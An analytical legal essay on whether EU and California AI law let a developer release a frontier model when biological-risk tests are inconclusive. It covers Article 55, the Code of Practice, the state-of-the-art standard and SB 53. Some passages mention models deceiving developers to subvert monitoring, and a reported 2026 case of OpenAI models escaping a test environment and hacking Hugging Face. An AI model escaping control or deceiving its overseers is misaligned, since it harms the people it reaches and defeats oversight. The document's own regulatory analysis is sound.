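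The AI Office is the last check, so much depends on how closely it reads what companies submit. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter wrote in July 2025 that the Office needed many more skilled staff, and supported a proposal to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access to documents is not enough. Companies also decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

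Signatories must justify their criteria and margins and, under Measure 10.1, keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The Office sees that record only if it asks for it, and the public sees much less. Companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the first enforcement test under the Act's rules. Because that test arose from incidents at the laboratories, it may reveal little about how strictly the Office will judge a company's reasons for a release.

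### Who has signed, and what a signature means in law

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Many of the other signatories build smaller models, to which this chapter does not apply unless they opt in. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

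Signing the Code does not create a contract with the European Commission, which says that the Code "does not impose obligations" and does not extend those in the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Signatories gain a simpler way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, since the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. The Commission promised not to reproach them for incomplete implementation in the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. CSET and the law article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describe the benefit as a presumption of conformity, but recital 41 of the Omnibus rules that out.

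A signatory that released a model contrary to Measure 4.2 would therefore not automatically break the law. It could not rely on the Code for that release, and would have to show the Commission by other means that it had met its duty to assess and mitigate risk. To punish the company, the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act, and would probably look first for evidence in the company's own Framework and Model Report.

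A company outside the Code could arguably release a model lawfully without having determined that its risk was acceptable, as long as its mitigation was adequate. The Commission calls the Code "a way" to demonstrate compliance, and a way of meeting a duty can involve more than the duty requires. This reading fits the Act's silence on acceptable risk better than the alternative view that Measure 4.2 binds every developer indirectly. The argument for that view is that if the Code adds nothing to the Act, the release condition must already be part of the duty to mitigate. There is slight support for this in the Commission's answers to common questions, which describe a model with safeguards as still presenting "(acceptable) systemic risk".

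Staying outside the Code still has disadvantages. The Commission suggests that non-signatories write a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. Meta would therefore probably have to show that it had an equivalent of Measure 4.2 or explain why it did not. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The example developer under the Code

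The example developer has signed the Code and plans to release its model on 15 December 2026. It should have had its Framework, including tiers for biological weapons, approved by 1 December. Suppose one tier is expert-level help. The tests do not settle whether the model has reached that tier, so the safety margin requires the company to proceed as if it had. The company cannot use the shortcut in Appendix 2 if the model scores higher than its predecessors, as one would expect of a new flagship.

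The release then depends on the filters. Under Appendix 3.3, a company must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more it relies on it, and this company relies on its filters almost entirely. The outside testers had only a few weeks, whereas the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and their partial successes left it unclear whether the filters would stop a patient attacker. On that evidence the company has not determined that the risk is acceptable, so under Measure 4.2 it should not release the model to the public. Article 55 alone would probably allow the release after repairs and new tests.

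The company could instead offer the model only to vetted laboratories, if it can determine that this narrower release is acceptably safe. It could block nearly all advanced biology questions, which would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers. It could also give the testers another 20 business days, which would push the launch into January.

The board could instead adopt a convenient criterion, under which filters are good enough if no tester has completely defeated them, and the model would pass. The company would have to defend the criterion in its Model Report, explain why the partial breaches did not require a wider margin, and record the change to its Framework. If it used the 15-day extension, the AI Office might not see the outside testers' results until about 7 January 2027, more than three weeks after the release.

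## State of the art as the legal measure of enough effort

Article 55 and the Code mainly regulate the developer's methods rather than setting a level of safety that every model must reach. They require the most important of these methods to be "state of the art". This standard defines how good a developer's tests must be, but not what follows if the developer uses the best tests in existence and they still give no clear answer.

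### Three standards in German technology law

Lawmakers have long used phrases like "state of the art" to regulate technology that changes faster than statutes do. The German Federal Constitutional Court gave a classic account of them in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor had sued to overturn its licence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Court held that this wording was not too vague, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and safety.

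The Court compared this wording with two weaker ones. "Generally recognized technical rules" is the easiest standard to apply, since an agency only has to find out what most practising engineers think, but majority opinion lags behind new technology. "State of the art" reduces the lag because a method can qualify before the profession has generally accepted it or confirmed it in practice, but agencies and courts then find it harder to establish the facts. The nuclear statute went further and tied the duty to scientific knowledge.

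*Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion from the Swiss environment office (BAFU), finds the same three types of clause in Swiss and EU law. The opinion defines the state of the art as a scientifically developed technique that businesses can use at an economically acceptable cost. *SMART* (2022), a paper on EU cybersecurity law, similarly takes it to mean at least the best available technique that is feasible for the operator.

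The standards differ most when no known precaution is good enough. Suppose that most factories use a chimney filter that catches 90 percent of a toxin, and a few use a newer one that catches 99 percent. Suppose also that toxicologists believe only 99.9 percent would protect the neighbours, and no filter can do that yet. A factory that must follow generally recognised rules can keep the common filter. A factory that must meet the state of the art has to install the newer one, which satisfies the clause although the neighbours are still at risk. Under the nuclear wording the factory would get no licence, because it has not taken a precaution that scientists consider necessary, even though nobody could have taken it.

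According to the Court, even the nuclear wording allows the authorities to license a reactor when they cannot exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of damage must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. The Court left it to the executive to decide how much of this residual risk to accept.

### What the phrase means in the Act and the Code

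German categories help to show what kind of clause Article 55 contains, though they do not bind EU institutions. The article's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". "Standardised" and "state of the art" conflict somewhat, because a protocol becomes standardised when many people have adopted it, and by then researchers may have found a better one.

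The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Commission's request for European AI standards does. The request, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), describes it as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings" and accepted as good practice in the field. It does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls the term vague to the point of being circular and, based on its use for medical devices, places it closer to current good practice in industry than to the highest precaution that technology allows.

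The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" is what the developers of the most advanced models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. The glossary also covers more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, but signatories do not generally have to use them.

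A test of laboratory skills that all the large developers use is best practice. If a university published a better test last month and others have reproduced its results, that test may be the state of the art under the Code, even if no developer uses it. Under the Commission's definition, it would probably still be experimental. A signatory may therefore have to do better testing than Article 55 alone requires of competitors that have not signed the Code.

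The Code requires the state of the art for the Framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and estimation, and the techniques that test whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, provided that they are sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them. So a company may use the same kind of biology filter as its rivals, but it has to test that filter with the best known attack techniques.

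Under the Code's first recital, signatories will often have to match or exceed the state of the art, but a less advanced method is enough if it allows the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". If a model fails every basic question about viruses, simple tests may be enough to rule out the risk that it could help someone cause biological harm. If the results are mixed, the developer has to use better methods. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) finds a similar principle in Measure 1.2, under which the depth of testing depends on the results of lighter tests.

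The recital determines which methods a developer may use. It does not require that the best methods conclusively rule out the risk, and nobody could promise that for a model whose pathogen designs are too dangerous to build.

### When the best methods leave the question open

Suppose the example developer postpones its launch and gives the outside testers another 20 business days. They use every technique in the published literature and several of their own. The expert panel still disagrees about how much the model would help with a biological weapon, and the testers still partly bypass the filters and cannot say whether a patient attacker would get further. Nobody in the field knows a better test. Whether the company has complied with Article 55 depends on what kind of duty the article imposes.

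Lawyers, particularly in France, distinguish duties of effort from duties of result. A surgeon has a duty of effort, to operate competently but not to cure the patient. A carrier has a duty of result, to deliver the parcel, and careful driving does not excuse losing it. If Article 55 imposes a duty of effort, the example developer has complied, at least as far as testing goes. If it imposes a duty of result, the developer must actually have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which it cannot show.

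The provisions on evaluation support reading the developer's duty as one of effort. Article 55(1)(a) describes how the developer must test, and a test that reflects the state of the art can be inconclusive. The Code requires rigorous testing, but its glossary calls for results "as accurate as scientifically possible", which leaves open that the best available science may not be accurate enough. Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning that their results usefully indicate how the model behaves outside the test. According to the glossary, a company may show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, for example by recording that nobody made the pathogen in the test.

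Two recitals support the same reading. Recital 115 of the Act recognizes that serious incidents may happen despite a developer's efforts, and under recital 10 of the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under a strict duty of result, by contrast, a catastrophe that the model contributed to would normally be strong evidence of a breach.

The best argument for a duty of result is that the words "state of the art" appear in Article 55(1)(a), on evaluation, but not in Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". This suggests that the limits of current knowledge excuse an inconclusive test but not an inadequate safeguard. A developer that does not know whether its filters work can hardly claim to have mitigated the risk. The Code's Commitment 5 supports this reading, because it requires safeguards "to ensure the systemic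 risks stemming from the model are acceptable". So does recital 9, under which signatories interpret the whole chapter in light of the objective to assess and mitigate risk.

This inference is weaker than it first appears. To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, which a company can do without reaching any particular level. The drafters of Article 55 specified a level when they wanted one, as in the duty to "ensure an adequate level" of cybersecurity in Article 55(1)(d). The Code's stronger language binds only those who rely on the Code. On balance, Article 55 imposes a duty of effort, though no court has had to decide this in a case like this one, and others may reasonably disagree. Christoph Winter, who edits a new commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential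 provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Carey (2025) goes further, arguing in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it.

A duty of effort can still prevent a general release. The Code lists staged access, which starts with vetted users and expands gradually, as an example of a safety mitigation. If careful developers normally limit access when doubt about a biological risk is unresolved, a company that opens its model to everyone despite such doubt has arguably not made the required effort. The Commission could argue this without proving that the model was dangerous or the risk unacceptable. The argument would be strongest against a company that had never considered a limited release.

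### Testing both readings against Measure 4.2

Measure 4.2 does not fit either reading neatly. It allows a signatory to release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. A duty of effort cannot explain this requirement, because the example developer has now done all the testing the Code could require and still may not release the model unless it can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

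But Measure 4.2 is not a duty of result either, because it does not require the risk to actually be acceptable. Suppose a company uses the best methods, allows a generous safety margin and concludes on good grounds that the risk is acceptable, and a terrorist then uses the model in an attack. The company must reassess the model and may have to withdraw it, but it did not breach the release condition at launch. A company can also always comply by not releasing the model, whereas a carrier who leaves the parcel in the depot has breached the duty to deliver it.

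The Code therefore treats the limits of science differently from Article 55. If nobody can safely test a pathogen design, a duty of effort does not require the developer to do so, because the law does not demand the impossible. Under the Code, the same limit counts against the developer, because the safety margin has to grow with the uncertainties in the assessment, and the model may no longer pass with a wider margin. German nuclear law similarly denies a licence to an applicant who has not taken the necessary precaution, but under the Code the developer itself decides whether its model passes.

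### Who decides what the state of the art is

The developer first chooses its methods, and in its records under Measure 10.1 it must justify relying on a particular method as best practice, state of the art or something more innovative. Developers also have an advantage in arguments about the forefront of testing, because much of the work happens inside their companies and some of it is too dangerous to publish. Under Recital 6, they can argue that their own new method advances the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

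Developers cannot settle the state of the art by themselves, because the Code defines it as going beyond what they accept. A memo by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), summarised in The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), notes that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to identify the state of the art or resolve competing claims. The memo argues that the wider community of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, should do so. A measure would qualify if it is technically feasible, strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, and is open to independent scrutiny.

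Under those criteria, a developer with an evidence gap would not have to run a test that nobody can yet run, because a measure must exist to be feasible. But under the memo's proportionality criterion, uncertainty about a risk would justify more demanding measures even at greater cost, so the developer could not defend a cheap test by pointing out that the danger was unproven.

Under the memo's proposal, anyone could submit evidence for a new method. The AI Office would assess it with help from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it under the Act, and list accepted measures in a register. This would make it much easier to tell a developer in advance that its tests are out of date. None of this is binding, but the Office already has some influence over the standard. Under Recital 9, signatories will interpret the Code in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act,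 and in 2025 the experts who led the drafting asked for continuing guidance on new developments. In October 2025 the Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC (2025), published outside reports to inform the application of the Act, including one on the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risks.

Standards bodies could displace the Code by publishing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Developers could then no longer rely on the Code under Article 55(2), and those that follow the standard would gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. No such standard appears to exist yet. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), European standard-setting for the Act began in May 2023, with completion projected for 2026. That work has centred on the Act's high-risk systems.

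A standard that covered only testing would give a developer no presumption that its safeguards were good enough. If standards bodies also adopt the Commission's definition of the state of the art, which leaves out experimental methods, a standard could be less demanding than the Code yet offer better legal protection. A company that moved from the Code to a standard without its own version of Measure 4.2 would no longer be committed to holding back a model whose risk it cannot determine to be acceptable.

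*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* asks whether standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it. In practice they probably do some of both. The danger is that standards become outdated, especially in fields that change quickly. By the time a committee finishes its work, every new model may pass the test that was the best available when the committee started.

The EU's courts will decide what "state of the art" means in law, but they may be reluctant to choose between rival tests, as German judges have been. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing against a nuclear plant, published by the doctors' anti-nuclear group IPPNW, quotes a summary of the Federal Administrative Court's 1985 ruling on the Wyhl reactor. Relying on the Kalkar decision, the court held that judges may not replace the executive's judgment of a scientific dispute, or the resulting risk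 estimate, with their own. If EU judges took that approach, the AI Office's view of a developer's methods would usually prevail, so long as the Office had considered the evidence properly.

### How far developers' tests meet the standard

Studies of developers' practice have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* searched the published documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the Code's safety measures. It numbers the measures as in a version of the Code with sixteen commitments instead of the final ten. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the Code's requirements are familiar, but a company's written policy does not show that the company follows it, or does so well. The study states that it makes no finding of legal compliance.

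Studies that assess quality are less favourable. CSET reported in July 2025 that risk thresholds were almost universally undefined, and cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Even those tests seemed to lack validity. CSET concluded that the Code was significantly more rigorous than existing best practice, as one would expect if the state of the art has to go beyond best practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' frameworks criterion by criterion. It credited one company with promising to publish its models' capabilities, test results and risk classifications, but for some criteria it found no relevant passage.

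The largest developers now publish far more about their biological tests than they did in 2025, and this material shows how hard it is to meet the Code's demand for accurate results. Anthropic, for example, admitted that its automated test of DNA design was scored unreliably, which is a defect in the test's internal validity. But Anthropic fell short of the state of the art only if someone had a better test.

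That situation may be common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, so even experts who agree on the most advanced method may not know how much protection it gives. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural testing, which judges a model by what it does when prompted, cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. If so, better behavioural tests will not close the evidence gap, and developers can fully meet the standard for testing without ever being able to show that the risk is acceptable.

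### "Industry-consensus best practices" in California

California's SB 53 uses a weaker phrase. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches, among other things, incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A practice has industry consensus only when most of the industry has accepted it, so the phrase corresponds to the "generally recognized technical rules" of the Kalkar decision and to the Code's "best practice". It has the same drawback, since a better test does not count until most companies have adopted it. Companies have little reason to adopt one quickly, because delay keeps the legal standard lower.

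SB 53 also calls for a description, whereas the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature found some developers' reporting inconsistent and insufficient, so it made standardised reporting mandatory. In a negligence case, following industry custom would help a developer but would not settle whether it had been careful enough.

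The example developer can satisfy California's wording fairly easily. It can explain which common tests it uses and how it decides whether to adopt new ones, and its duty to incorporate best practices does not depend on whether those tests were conclusive. If its rivals also give outside testers only a few weeks, that may even be the consensus practice.

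## California, 2024–2025: from a proposed release ban to a disclosure law

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned some releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025, he signed its replacement, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, do what they have published, and not mislead anyone about it, but sets no limit on the risk itself. A developer that lacks the evidence to show that its model's risk is acceptable can therefore still release the model in California, provided that it does not claim to know the model is safe.

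### The ban that failed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensively modified versions of them. Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from releasing such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer could then have used the model only for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

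Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. The definition extended to other grave harms of comparable severity.

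The bill did not define "unreasonable" or shift the burden of proof to the developer, so the state's Attorney General, who would have enforced the ban, would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. This would have been difficult, though not hopeless, when the developer lacked evidence about the risk, because a court could have treated a substantial chance that the model had a dangerous capability as part of the risk.

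The bill's duties of reasonable care would have been easier to enforce. Before training a model, the bill required the developer to adopt a written safety protocol, with requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce an unreasonably risky model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards.

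A company could have done all this and still not known what its model could do. The dispute would then have been about how careful the company had been. The bill listed four considerations: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risk. If rivals gave outside testers six weeks and one company gave them three, the comparison would have counted against that company, whatever the testers found.

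The bill also came close to requiring developers to admit an evidence gap in writing. Within 30 days of the first release, and every year after that, a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement had to assess the likelihood that the protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if the company followed it. A safety case would have gone further by requiring the executive to conclude that the risk was acceptable and argue for that conclusion. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year.

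The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action. Civil penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a model whose training compute cost $500 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. An injunction had no such condition, so a court could have halted a release before anyone was harmed.

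### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by their size instead of by the risk of their use, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones that did harmless work. This objection was to the bill's scope, and it does not imply that companies should be free to release models whose risk is unreasonable. A ban covering dangerous models of any size would have answered it. Yet the law Newsom eventually signed kept the size threshold and dropped the ban.

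After the veto, the Governor convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reported in March that the group had asked lawmakers to consider requiring companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities, having independent third parties evaluate models, and protecting whistleblowers. The group also asked lawmakers to assess whether a system was needed to inform the government of harmful models. It published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

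The report's approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. The law should therefore start by generating evidence. It should trust companies to design their own risk management, require them to disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the power to check. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the guide, had co-led the working group, so the guide's support for the approach is unsurprising.

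The reasoning is plausible, since nobody in the field agrees on what the tests mean. A statutory risk limit set in 2024 would have relied on worse tests than today's, which are still inconclusive. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves. If an unclear result has no legal consequence, a company has little reason to pay for slower, more expensive tests that might give a clear one.

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt a second bill around the group's recommendations. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents it as building on "trust, but verify". A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Amendments that July, described in another Assembly analysis, would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their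 capability thresholds and whether they could still shut it down. The final law is narrower and does not expressly require either disclosure, though an honest summary of test results would usually reveal a crossed threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Who SB 53 covers

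The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

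Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to publish a framework or any account of their risk assessments. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could therefore release it without mentioning that its biology tests were inconclusive.

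The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

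The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore argue in its defence that a textbook contains similar information, but not that a competitor's chatbot provides it. The textbook defence is limited because much of the help that worries biologists is troubleshooting a particular experiment, which no book does.

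A developer cannot skip its assessment just because nobody has established that its model is dangerous. The main duties cover capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and the "potential" for one, so they apply before any dispute over whether a risk is "material". Such a dispute would therefore seldom matter. If it did, a developer that does not know whether its model gives expert-level help might argue that it has no material risk to manage, and the Attorney General could reply that a 10 percent chance of such help is material when more than 50 people could die.

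### The threshold of 10^26 operations

California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. In a hypothetical but realistic case, 25,000 chips each performing 10^15 useful operations a second would reach it in about 46 days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then updates it three times, using 10^25 operations each time, the third update makes it a frontier model.

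In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption that follows from the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. California's threshold allows neither adjustment, so the law covers a harmless model above it but not a model just below it that can design a pathogen. Soon after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold would not capture the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. It also warned that more efficient training could leave more capable models below the threshold.

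Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 was written for, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, which seems to put them below the law's threshold. The statute counts both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the training that comes after. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a clarification on Twitter confirmed that Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If this second-hand report is right, Kaplan's figure and the statutory one measure roughly the same thing.

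Most of the year's Claude models would then not count as frontier models under California law. The law would not require transparency reports for them, and its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, which covers only "frontier models", would not apply. Many of them probably exceed the EU's threshold, so Anthropic would have to give the EU assessments of models that California does not regulate.

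The law may still cover Anthropic, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model with more than 10^26 operations. A reply to backslashN's post notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, to have exceeded that threshold. If they did, the full set of duties applies to the models that matter most for biological risk, and the gap concerns models trained with less compute. Those could still be dangerous, because if training methods keep improving, next year's smaller models may be able to do what this year's largest can.

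By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would do badly on all three criteria, and nobody could tell whether it covered a model with an evidence gap. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but companies can calculate how much they use.

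### Write, implement, comply with and publish

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a frontier AI framework. The framework is a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and it must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects.

| What the framework must address | What the developer decides for itself |
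|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which ones to adopt, and how |
| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| 3. Mitigations based on those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
| 4. Review of the assessments, and of whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding on release or extensive internal use | What "adequate" means and who judges it |
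| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to involve, for how long and with what access |
| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers an update |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | How much protection they need |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to look for incidents and what to do about them |
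| 9. Internal governance to ensure that the company follows these processes | Who is responsible |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | How to assess and limit it |

The fourth subject comes closest to a condition for release. It presupposes that someone examines the evidence before a launch and judges whether the safeguards are adequate, but it does not require a favourable judgment. A framework could provide that the board reviews the tests and, if they are inconclusive, weighs the remaining risk against the benefits of release. That would satisfy the clause, which requires only that the company describe its approach.

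A court might read more into the Act, because the legislature instructed courts to construe it liberally and defined a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document under which no test result could ever delay a launch arguably mitigates nothing, and the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to publish a compliant framework. This argument would work against an almost empty framework, but it would not give a court a standard for how much risk is too much. The bill's history also counts against a broader reading, since the same legislature had passed an explicit release ban a year earlier and left it out of SB 53.

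The words "comply with" give a framework legal force, so a developer's own promise can become a legal condition on release. If a developer promises to withhold a model until it has shown that the risk is acceptable, it breaks the law by releasing the model without having shown this. The developer may change the promise, and it has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification. The public could therefore learn of a looser rule several weeks after the launch that prompted it. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year.

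### What the developer must report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card, the technical document they already publish with a new model.

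The Act requires a summary of the results, so a large developer with inconclusive tests must report that they were inconclusive. The developer does not have to argue that the risk is acceptable, as signatories of the EU's Code must in their Model Reports. It also does not have to send the report to an authority for comment. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as a release, so they can test it for months before the developer has to publish anything.

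Companies may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as these concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, since the details of a failed biology filter would help an attacker. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers of investigation, and verification is therefore weaker than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests.

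Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office. They cover dangers that no customer would notice, such as a model that evades monitoring while it writes its developer's code. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval for internal use, or allow the Office to forbid it.

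All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
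- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Neither an evidence gap nor the discovery that a filter does not work is one of these. Suppose a company learns a month after release that a simple trick gives users access to all of its model's knowledge of pathogens. The company need not tell the state unless someone has used the trick to cause harm. Under the Code of Practice, the same discovery would probably require a signatory to update its Model Report and reassess the risk.

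An attack in 2026 showed how narrow SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody is a critical safety incident only if it does more than $1 billion in property damage, or if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 might have covered the attack, because it would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which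 it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### No false or misleading claims

For a developer that cannot demonstrate acceptable risk, the Act's most important clause is the one that prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban applies to advertisements, interviews and testimony as well as to the documents that the Act requires.

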